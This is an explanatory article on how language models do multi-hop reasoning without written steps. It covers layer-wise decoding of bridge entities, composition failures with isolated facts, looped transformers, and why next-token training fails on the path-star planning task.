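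If the model works through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. In Llama 3 8B, it often didn't:

| Hops | Questions where both were decodable | Answer in an earlier layer | Answer in an earlier layer or the same one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, but more than a third of individual questions had the reverse order. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity on average, at layer 4.2 compared with layer 5.6.

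The evidence from GPT-J is weaker. Its average for the first bridge entity came before its average for the answer at every length, and Liu and colleagues give question-by-question percentages only for Llama. But the data from *Hopping Too Late* contain hints of early answers. At the last token, the answer appeared before the bridge entity on average in three of the study's four Llama models, although the averages cover different sets of prompts.

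Liu and colleagues propose that models recall broadly and select later. In their account, the early feed-forward blocks retrieve many associated facts at once, at several positions in the prompt. A question that mentions a song, a performer and a spouse might bring up "Yoko Ono" before the model has settled on "John Lennon". Attention in the deeper layers then picks out the answer from what the model has recalled. They write the probability of the right answer as a sum over routes, which in simplified form is

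P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise route) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(direct recall succeeds) + other routes

This formula suggests why direct recall might matter more on longer questions. Suppose, for illustration, that the model uses the two routes equally often, each hop succeeds 80% of the time, and direct recall succeeds 30% of the time whatever the length. The stepwise route succeeds 64% of the time on two-hop questions but only 41% on four-hop questions. Direct recall's share of the right answers therefore rises from 32% to 42%, even though direct recall has not improved. Liu and colleagues call their interpretation of the early signals a hypothesis.

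They also suggest that back-patching a vector from a high layer may help by strengthening the early recall of the answer, rather than by giving the model time for a second lookup. The repair rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Does the order of appearance show the order of computation?

The layer at which an entity is first detected depends heavily on the tool. *MicroLens* compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, which corrects for differences in how layers represent information by estimating how a small change to a vector would affect the model's later outputs, averaged over many texts. At the word "Dallas", the Jacobian lens detected the state from layer 7, while the logit lens didn't detect it until layer 22. If a capital were detected at layer 15, it would therefore seem to come after the state according to the Jacobian lens, but before it according to the logit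 lens.

Researchers train the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens, to predict the model's final output from its earlier vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final output instead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes' descriptions of early vectors can be close to random and may mention a common entity, such as a country, by coincidence. When they filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question, the reversal in Llama's four-hop averages remained, though under one filter it shrank to less than a fifth of a layer.

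Even accurately detecting a piece of information early on doesn't show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in its activations both when it continued the passage and when it named a famous author in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so only naming the author depended on the detected word.

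Liu and colleagues ran a causal test in which they added noise to the subject of the question, copied one of the resulting activations into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than disturbing the subject did, especially on longer questions. The same disturbance had a much smaller effect in Llama 3 8B. The early signals at the end of the question therefore matter least in Llama, the model with the clearest evidence of early answers. This is a problem for the view that Llama's answers come mainly from direct recall, although a weak effect could still change the answer when two candidates are almost equally likely.

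A better way to test whether the model finds the bridge entity before the answer is to change each separately and see how deep in the model each change still affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such replacements produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

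In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the animal swap had worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs, at least on the prompts where the swap worked. When a swap failed, the model may have relied on a direct association, or the swap may have missed part of the model's representation of the animal.

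The order in which entities become decodable therefore neither confirms nor rules out that the model computes them in sequence. The causal tests support the sequential account for many two-hop questions but don't rule out direct recall alongside it. For three- and four-hop questions, the early answers in Llama 3 8B give reason to doubt that the model always resolves one entity per group of layers, but nobody has run the animal-and-legs test on those questions.

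### Intermediate results at filler positions

If a model does part of its work at filler tokens, the intermediate results should be readable there. *Reading Between the Dots* looked for them in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The tasks included recalling two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and adding them, with a row of filler dots between the question and the answer.

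Adding dots shifted some of DeepSeek's attention away from the question. Without dots, the position that produces the answer directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question. With dots, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and a row of 100 dots received 18%. The dots also attended to the question and to each other, so information travelled from the question through the dots to the answer.

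The logit lens showed what some of that information was. On the addition task, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When DeepSeek answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had usually recalled the facts but failed to add them.

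To check that the model uses these results, the researchers replaced only the stored information that later tokens read from the dots, using the information from another question. Each pair of questions added the same number to different facts, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" After this change, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For sums of two recalled numbers, replacing the information at just the 12 dots where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of replacing it across the whole row. The other 41 positions had little effect.

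The researchers then tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They added up the logit-lens scores across the filler and looked at the top two tokens of the right type, such as numbers. These included the correct intermediate results in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When a question asked for one letter of an unstated name, such as the last letter of Haryana's capital city, the top two included the name 67% of the time in DeepSeek and 62% in Kimi, counting names written in Chinese.

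Giving the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model raised the success rate to between 82% and 94%. Some of this improvement came from inference. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek's lists with random ones, the second model still named both correct numbers 39% of the time, down from 82%, presumably because it could work them out from other tokens, such as 74 from "tungsten".

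The method finds only results that can be named by a word or number, and the researchers chose tasks that have such results. On systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth with 25 filler dots as without them, but spread over more positions. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is a visual comparison on a single task, but it fits the view that filler helps with parallel work and not with consecutive steps.

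## Why can a model know two facts and fail to combine them?

AI companies rarely disclose what text their models were trained on, so when a commercial model fails on a two-hop question, outsiders can't tell whether the two facts appeared together in that text, or whether either was used in a longer chain. Some researchers therefore invent facts and control exactly how they appear in training. In their experiments, a model can state a fact on request and still be unable to use it as the second step of a chain.

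### Invented couples

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a study by Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans, used 693 invented chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on these facts (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written reasoning, so the models had examples to imitate. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents and in 30 different wordings. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

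The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered most two-hop questions when they could write down the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance. Llama and Qwen also gave the right city no more probability than they gave a city taken from another question.

A model may fail because it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, and so identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. Another experiment forced the right order in Llama by training only the first dozen layers on the marriages, and then only the next dozen on the birthplaces. Two-hop accuracy did not improve.

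In another attempt, they rewarded Llama for representing the spouse in its vector at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the attempt doesn't show whether a model that represents the right spouse could then find the birthplace.

The researchers also tested Llama, but not the other models, in three easier settings. Its accuracy rose above chance when the two facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. However, a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can learn to link the two directly, without going through Hay. When the researchers put facts about ten other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance. Llama also scored above chance without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts about the couple in question and ten others.

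The third setting is the best evidence that Llama can combine facts from its weights. The researchers taught it invented facts that mention real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created Nadia's favorite language. Llama had learned about Scala's creator in its original training, and no document linked that person to Nadia. Across 63 types of question, it answered correctly about 20% of the time. It knew the real second fact only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both facts.

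### Practised facts and isolated facts

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes the study by Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) that introduced the usual setup for experiments on small models trained from scratch. Wang's team trained a transformer on an artificial graph and kept going long after it had memorised its training questions. Eventually it began to answer new two-hop questions correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The model had learned to find the bridge entity in its lower layers and use it in its upper layers. But it could do this only with facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions, so it couldn't combine facts it had learned only on their own.

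*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, uses the same kind of graph, with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 facts per entity, or 40,000 facts in total. The training data for its eight-layer transformer included all of these facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts. On average, each of these practised facts was the first hop in about seven questions and the second hop in about seven others. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, appeared in none of these questions.

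The study divides its test questions into four groups according to whether each hop is practised (I, for in-distribution) or isolated (O, for out-of-distribution). Suppose the model has learned these four facts:

- Ada's teacher is Ben (practised).
- Dev's teacher is Ben (isolated).
- Ben's employer is Cora (practised).
- Ben's rival is Finn (isolated).

Each pair of a teacher fact with a fact about Ben gives a question from a different group:

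| Group | Question | Steps | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Who is Ada's teacher's employer? | Ada → Ben → Cora | 100% |
| Test-OI | Who is Dev's teacher's employer? | Dev → Ben → Cora | Over 80% |
| Test-IO | Who is Ada's teacher's rival? | Ada → Ben → Finn | Almost zero |
| Test-OO | Who is Dev's teacher's rival? | Dev → Ben → Finn | Almost zero |

The Test-II question is also new to the model, which has seen both facts in other two-hop questions but never in this combination. The questions about Dev's teacher's employer and Ada's teacher's rival each contain one isolated fact, and the model fails only the question about Ada. So an isolated fact makes little difference as the first hop, but the model can hardly ever use it as the second.

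The model acquired these abilities in stages. It memorised the training questions first, and at that point the logit lens showed the final answer but no clear sign of the bridge entity. With more training it began to solve Test-II questions, and later Test-OI questions. It had still not learned to solve Test-IO or Test-OO questions after 3.5 million training steps.

### How the model represents Ben

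Each question is three tokens, such as "Ada", "teacher" and "employer". By layer 5, the model's vector at "teacher" represents Ben, Ada's teacher. Layers 6 to 8 then combine this vector with "employer" to find Cora, Ben's employer.

To see why the model becomes able to name Dev's teacher's employer, the researchers tested whether it represents Ben the same way however it arrives at him. They took a two-hop question from training and replaced the bridge entity's layer-5 vector with one from a single fact that leads to the same entity. In the example, they would run the model on "Dev, teacher" and copy the resulting vector into "Ada, teacher, employer". If the model still answers "Cora", its upper layers can use either vector for Ben.

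Early in training, such replacements usually failed. Vectors from practised facts became interchangeable first, at about the time that Test-II accuracy rose. Vectors from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as Test-OI accuracy rose. Replacing the vector with random noise made the model fail, so its answers depended on the vector's contents. Interchangeability explains Test-OI well, because once the model represents Dev's teacher in the same way as Ada's teacher, it can reuse everything it has learned to do with Ben.

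### Why an isolated fact fails as the second hop

Ben's rival is a different problem because the model needs that fact in its upper layers, where it never learned it. When the model learns the single fact "Ben, rival, Finn", its lower layers can find Finn directly from the word "Ben". By layer 5, the vector at "rival" already represents Finn, so the upper layers only have to turn it into the output "Finn".

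In the question about Ada's teacher's rival, the lower layers find Ben. The upper layers receive a vector for Ben and have to look up his rival, but training on the single fact never required them to do this. They can look up Ben's employer because the two-hop training questions required them to learn that fact. In effect, the model has to store a fact twice, in the lower layers to answer direct questions and in the upper layers to use it as a second hop.

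Several experiments support this explanation. For single facts, a fixed linear formula could predict the model's final vector from its layer-5 vector almost perfectly, so the upper layers do little more than change the vector's format. The same kind of formula fitted much less well for two-hop questions. Blocking the last token from attending to the one before it in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts, but cut accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

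The most direct evidence comes from training the upper layers on the missing facts. The researchers fed layers 6 to 8 the vectors for pairs like Ben and "rival", and trained those layers to output the matching answer, in this case "Finn". Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially, even though the researchers added no two-hop questions about isolated facts.

### Running the same layers twice

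A looped transformer needs only one copy of each fact. In the looped version of the eight-layer model, the upper four layers have the same weights as the lower four, so the model runs four layers twice. Given "Ada, teacher, rival", it can find Ben on the first run. It can then find Finn on the second run, because the same weights have already learned the single fact that Finn is Ben's rival.

This works only if the vector for Ben after the first run resembles the one that the word "Ben" produces at the start. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. Sharing the weights pushes the model towards a common format, because the same layers have to process both vectors.

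The study tried loops in two types of transformer, on the artificial graph and on natural-language facts from Wikidata:

| Looped model and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, artificial graph | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, artificial graph | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

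The size of the improvement is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports that the looped model's accuracy is about 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO. It also reports that deeper looped models do better, which may explain the difference. But even the lowest scores are far above the ordinary model's near-zero accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO.

The researchers also tried to get the same benefit without a loop, by separately training the upper four layers on the word-level vectors for every individual fact. Accuracy on Test-IO rose to nearly 100%, as expected if those layers now had their own copies of the facts. But accuracy on Test-OI fell from over 80% to about 6%, apparently because the extra training disturbed the common format that had let the model treat Dev's teacher like Ada's.

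Looping may not remove the mismatch completely. *DiscoLoop* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the model learns to combine facts from one graph and must then combine facts it has seen only individually from another. According to Venuto and Venuto, the paper finds a further bottleneck in how looped models represent intermediate results and proposes a modified loop to address it.

### Changing the training data instead

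Venuto and Venuto solved the problem without a loop. They kept an ordinary eight-layer transformer and changed how they presented the single facts to it. In "Ben, rival, Finn", "rival" is the second token, but in "Ada, teacher, rival" it is the third. They therefore added a second version of each single fact, with a meaningless placeholder at the front, so that "rival" was the third token there too.

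On a graph with 200 entities, accuracy on questions made of two isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%. On the full graph with 2,000 entities, it rose more slowly and had not reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect it to reach 100% with more training, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

The placeholder had to appear with practised facts as well as isolated ones, because the model still failed when only the isolated facts had it. When only some of the isolated facts had it, the model partly succeeded on the small graph and failed on the large one. It also failed, even on practised facts, if training contained no two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the model learns how to use the practised facts from two-hop questions, and that the shared format extends this to the isolated facts.

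That explanation is a hypothesis, because they measured only accuracy and didn't examine the model's layers. It also doesn't follow from the account in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The placeholder doesn't prevent the lower layers from finding Finn on their own, so it isn't obvious why the upper layers would learn the fact. Perhaps some of the original failure came from word position rather than the depth at which the model stored the fact. Repeating the layer-5 experiments on the new model could help settle this.

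### 100,000 invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in ordinary English in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer, a city of work, a friend and an enemy. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on short biographies of all of them. For half of the people, the training text also included two-hop statements. The friends and enemies of people in this exposed half were also in it, so the other 50,000 never appeared in a two-hop statement.

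The researchers compared nine formats for the extra text. Some named the bridge entity and others left it out, and some used sentences while others used structured records, which list an entity, a relation and a value. After this training, they fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested them on everyone else. Five of the formats show the pattern:

| Extra text about the exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
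|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 1% | 1% |
| "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." | 2% | 2% |
| "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." | 54% | 1% |
| The same as a record, with the friend unnamed | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, with the friend both named and unnamed | 76% | 1% |

The models failed on the unexposed people even though they knew the facts. With the first format in the table, they answered 97% of single-fact questions about these people correctly. The best format for two-hop questions reduced this to 82%, since the extra text left less room for biographies. But two-hop accuracy for unexposed people was zero even when Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which a model got both single facts right. Versions of GPT-2 with up to 774 million parameters did no better, and neither did a small Llama-style model.

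The 76% accuracy is weaker evidence of composition than it may seem, because the training text could state a person's two-hop facts outright. A model asked where Marcus's friend was born might just recall the sentence with the answer. Two results suggest that it did. When the text always named the friend, Delia, and so never linked Marcus directly to Ashford, accuracy stayed at 2%. And with the best format, the model answered 76% of all questions correctly but only 60% of those for which it knew both single facts. If it were combining the facts, it should have done better on those questions.

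Karmim and colleagues also think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method. They conclude that a model must see facts in two-hop contexts during pretraining before it can combine them. Their experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the questions about unexposed people all use isolated facts for both hops and so belong to the hardest group, Test-OO. It didn't test whether the models could answer questions about an unexposed person whose friend was exposed, which would correspond to Test-OI.

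### The cost of each extra hop

Even when a model is trained on every fact, longer chains of facts require much more training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on invented people connected by relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". The training data included all the single facts and some of the questions, and the test used the remaining questions. This test corresponds to Test-II, the easiest group.

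The models reached nearly perfect accuracy on questions with two, three and four hops, but the number of training questions they needed grew quickly with each added hop. The table shows the smallest tested number of training questions that gave more than 80% accuracy, and its share of all possible questions.

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | Share of possible questions | 500 people, 20 relations | Share of possible questions |
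|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions the model needed by four or five in the smaller dataset and by ten in the larger one. Yao and colleagues describe this as exponential growth, though three chain lengths are limited evidence of a trend. The training questions needed also made up a smaller share of all possible questions as hops were added. A model trained on one-eighth of the four-hop questions could answer the rest, so it hadn't merely memorised its training set.

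The main difficulty seems to be the number of ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop combinations. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples instead of two million, although each question still involved four facts.

Teaching the shorter chains first also helped a great deal. Models that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, needed only 100,000 four-hop examples on the larger dataset, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. The gradual approach apparently lets a model learn the first lookup in its lower layers and then build the later ones on top.

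Longer chains also need more layers. On the smaller dataset, a model needed three layers to get more than 90% of two-hop questions right, four layers for three-hop questions and five for four-hop questions:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

In a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, changing the first bridge entity affected the answer mainly at layer 1, and changing the second affected it mainly at layers 2 and 3. Changing later entities affected the answer at still deeper layers. The model looked up one entity after another, as the sequential account of two-hop reasoning predicts.

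Yao and colleagues also prove that the required depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops. If L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer, then for some sets of relations

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof compares how much information attention can carry with how much the question requires. In these questions, the relations come before the person's name, so information about the relations can reach the final tokens only through attention. All the heads together can pass on at most 4LpdH bits. Chains of k relations can produce at least (3/2)ᵏ different mappings from people to answers, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. The heads must be able to pass on that many bits, which gives the inequality. The proof assumes that the person's name doesn't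 affect where the heads attend, and it is unknown whether the result holds without this assumption.

However, the bound is far too weak to explain the table. For GPT-2 small, with 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle any chain of up to that many hops. The evidence that real models need roughly one more layer for each hop comes from the experiments, which Yao and colleagues describe as preliminary.

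### Why do large models succeed on natural facts?

These small models almost never combine two isolated facts, yet the best commercial models answer many two-hop questions about the real world. One explanation is that few well-known facts are isolated. People often write about "the capital of her home state" or "the wife of the band's singer" without naming the state or the singer. Predicting the next words of such sentences gives a model practice in using facts about, say, Texas or John Lennon as a second hop. A fact about an obscure person may appear only next to that person's name, so the model gets no such practice with it.

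The experiment with Nadia and Scala fits this explanation. The models succeeded when the first fact was invented and the second was familiar, as the small models did in Test-OI. They failed when both facts were invented, which corresponds to Test-OO. But nobody has counted how often real training text uses the facts about Scala as a second hop, so the match is only suggestive.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans offer another explanation, which they haven't tested either. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The two representations may be too different for the result of the first lookup to start the second. This would explain why putting the facts in layers in the right order didn't help, since the second lookup still wouldn't start. Familiar entities appear in so many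 contexts that a model may have learned one representation for both uses, as the small model eventually did for Ben.

The amount of practice may also matter. In the fine-tuning experiment, the models saw 450 example chains, and each spouse belonged to only one of them. The small model on the artificial graph saw 273,600 two-hop questions, which repeatedly used the same entities. Wang's team found that the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts influences whether a model learns to combine facts or memorises answers, and Balesni, Korbak and Evans acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low.

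Natural text also places related facts near each other. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia articles, either one at a time or in groups related to the same question, to test whether this helps. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 58.6% with single articles to 64.6% with groups of four, then fell to 57.7% with groups of ten. Most of the benefit of pairing articles disappeared when the model couldn't attend from one article to the other. The benefit also depended on changing the groups with each pass through the data. Keeping the same pairs throughout gave 57.0%, slightly worse than no grouping.

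However, the models in this study wrote out the articles they remembered before answering. Prato and colleagues still call the reasoning latent because the facts come from the model's memory and not from the prompt. Their results show that grouping related articles helps a model recall the right ones, but not that it helps a model combine facts in a single forward pass.

Scale and architecture could also affect whether a model combines two facts. A very large model might have room to store a popular fact at several depths, which would give it the second copy that the small models lacked. A looped model would need only one copy, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly looped. Neither idea has been tested on a commercial model, and the controlled experiments that trained models from scratch used much smaller models.

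Some of these explanations make different predictions. Suppose researchers trained a large model on the invented fact that Texas keeps its archives in a made-up town, always referring to the state as "Texas", and then asked where the state containing Dallas keeps its archives. If a model can use a fact as a second hop only after training has used it that way, it should fail, because this fact is new. If it only needs a good representation of the bridge entity, it should often succeed, because it already has one for Texas. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested an invented first hop with a familiar second hop, but not the reverse.

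## Why does next-token training fail on the path-star task?

Unlike a two-hop question, which has only one route, the path-star task requires the model to choose between several. After training on hundreds of thousands of solved examples, the model may still choose no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to show that ordinary next-token training can fail on a planning problem with an easy solution. They blame the way training reveals the answer to the model one token at a time.

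### Errors in generation and failures in training

A common criticism of language models is that their errors accumulate. If a model gets each token wrong with probability e, and the answer has L tokens, the probability that the whole answer is right is

(1 − e)ᴸ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of containing no errors. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an open empirical question whether real systems behave this way, especially when a verifier guides them.

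Bachmann and Nagarajan instead question whether training produces a good next-token predictor in the first place. The formula assumes that the model predicts the next token well whenever the text so far is correct. Such a model has learned how to solve the problem and only makes occasional mistakes while writing out the solution, so a program that checks its work and backtracks might be enough to fix them.

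The probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities, so a suitable next-token predictor exists for any task if the model is powerful enough to represent it. But training isn't guaranteed to find that predictor.

The usual training method is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer and is given all the correct earlier tokens, even those it would have got wrong. When it generates an answer by itself, it has only the prompt and its own output. A rule that relies on part of the correct answer can therefore work perfectly in training and fail during generation.

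### A graph with three arms

A path-star graph has a start node at its centre and several separate arms of equal length. In this example, the centre is node 7 and there are three arms:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 3 → 6 → 0

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, with the node nearer the centre first in each edge. It then names the start and the goal, which is the end of one of the arms:

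5→1, 7→3, 2→9, 1→8, 6→0, 7→5, 9→4, 7→2, 3→6; start 7, goal 8

The correct answer is the path 7, 5, 1, 8. Every graph has new random labels, so remembering that 5 led to 8 in this one doesn't help with the others.

Going forwards from 7, the model has three edges to choose from, and nothing about nodes 2, 5 and 3 shows which is right. It could follow all three arms to their ends and see which one reaches 8, but going backwards from 8 is much easier. Only one edge leads into 8, and it comes from 1. Only one edge leads into 1, and it comes from 5, which is next to the centre. The model can therefore find the path with two lookups, without choosing between edges, and then write it in reverse.

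The task is hard because the model has to do both lookups before it writes anything useful. Its only real decision is which node to choose first after the centre. This is called the leading node, and here it is node 5.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the model makes three predictions for this path:

| Path revealed so far | Node to predict | Edges leaving the last revealed node |
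|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 7→2, 7→5, 7→3 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | 5→1 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | 1→8 |

The model can predict nodes 1 and 8 without planning by finding the edge that starts at the last revealed node and copying the node at its other end. It can't predict node 5 this way, because three edges leave node 7.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues and gave wrong answers when the trainer was absent. Transformers can easily learn the rule with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

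Suppose a model has learned only the cheat and gives nodes 2, 5 and 3 a probability of one-third each. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10, for node 5 and zero for nodes 1 and 8, and the average over the three predicted nodes is

(ln 3) / 3 ≈ 0.37

A model that guessed at random among all ten nodes would have an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. The cheat removes 84% of this loss, but the model still finds the right path only one time in three. With longer arms, the loss is even more misleading. On a graph with two arms of 20 nodes each, counting the centre, a model that uses only the cheat has an average loss of (ln 2)/19, or about 0.04, and picks the wrong arm half the time.

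Training on more graphs wouldn't expose the cheat, because it works on all of them. The cheat relies on being given part of the correct answer, so it fails as soon as the model has to generate the path itself, even on graphs of the kind it was trained on. Shortcuts in two-hop questions keep working on new questions of the same kind because they rely on patterns in the questions.

### Why the leading node is hard to learn

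Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that once the model predicts the later nodes correctly, the leading node becomes harder to learn, because the later nodes were the model's best source of help in learning it.

Without the cheat, the model would have to work out node 1 from the prompt alone, which would teach it to look up the edge that leads into 8. Finding node 5 would then take only one more lookup of the same kind. With the cheat, the model already predicts nodes 1 and 8 almost perfectly, so their loss is close to zero and they have almost no effect on its weights. Almost all the remaining loss comes from node 5, and to predict it the model has to learn both lookups at once.

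A model that gets only one of the two lookups right does about as badly as a model that gets neither right, so learning one lookup barely lowers the loss. A correct lookup finds the edge that ends in a given node and reads the label just before that node. Suppose the model's first lookup instead reads the label two places before. In the list of edges above, this takes it from 8 to 9 instead of to 1. A correct second lookup then takes it from 9 to 2, and the model picks the wrong arm. With the edges in another order, the same mistake would lead somewhere else.

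Bachmann and Nagarajan express this as a lower bound on the time it takes to learn the task. Let C be the set of operations the model might use at each step, |C| the number of them, and l the number of steps. There are |C|ˡ possible sequences of operations. If only the correct sequence does better than the others, the learner has to search through them by brute force, so the time required is at least proportional to

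|C|ˡ

With ten possible operations, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 10,000 sequences of four. (They use l for the length of an arm as well. An arm of l nodes, counting the centre, needs only l − 2 lookups to get from the goal to the leading node, but the growth is still exponential.)

The bound assumes that the task requires a chain of separate steps, that a mistake in any step changes the answer, and that the learner has no useful bias towards the right sequence. Bachmann and Nagarajan list cases where these assumptions fail. For example, a model may have seen path-finding worked out step by step during pretraining. If the graph's arms are short enough, the model has few sequences to search. A model that tends to repeat the same operation at every step has only |C| possibilities to try, however long the arm is. This last case matters because the backward solution repeats a single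 operation. A transformer might also find a parallel method that doesn't go through the steps one by one.

The bound describes an idealised learner, because gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights, doesn't work through a list of possible programs. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their arguments are empirical and conceptual, not formally proved. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) later connected the task to parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is also all-or-nothing, since a learner that ignores one random bit can do no better than guess.

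### Results on 200,000 graphs

To test the argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models. They trained two from scratch: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba, which has a recurrent memory instead of attention. The third, GPT-2 Large, has 36 layers and had already been trained to predict ordinary text.

For each shape of graph, the researchers generated 200,000 training examples with node labels drawn from 100 values. The test graphs had the same number of arms and the same arm length as the training graphs, so the models didn't have to generalise to larger problems. The researchers trained the models from scratch for up to 500 passes through the data, in case performance improved late, as in grokking. GPT-2 Large usually fitted the training data after about ten passes.

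The table shows how often each model generated the whole path correctly. The number of nodes per arm includes the centre.

| Arms | Nodes per arm | Random choice of arm | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

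On graphs with up to ten arms, the models did about as well as picking an arm at random and following it to the end. The 20-arm graphs are a separate case because the models struggled to fit even the training data.

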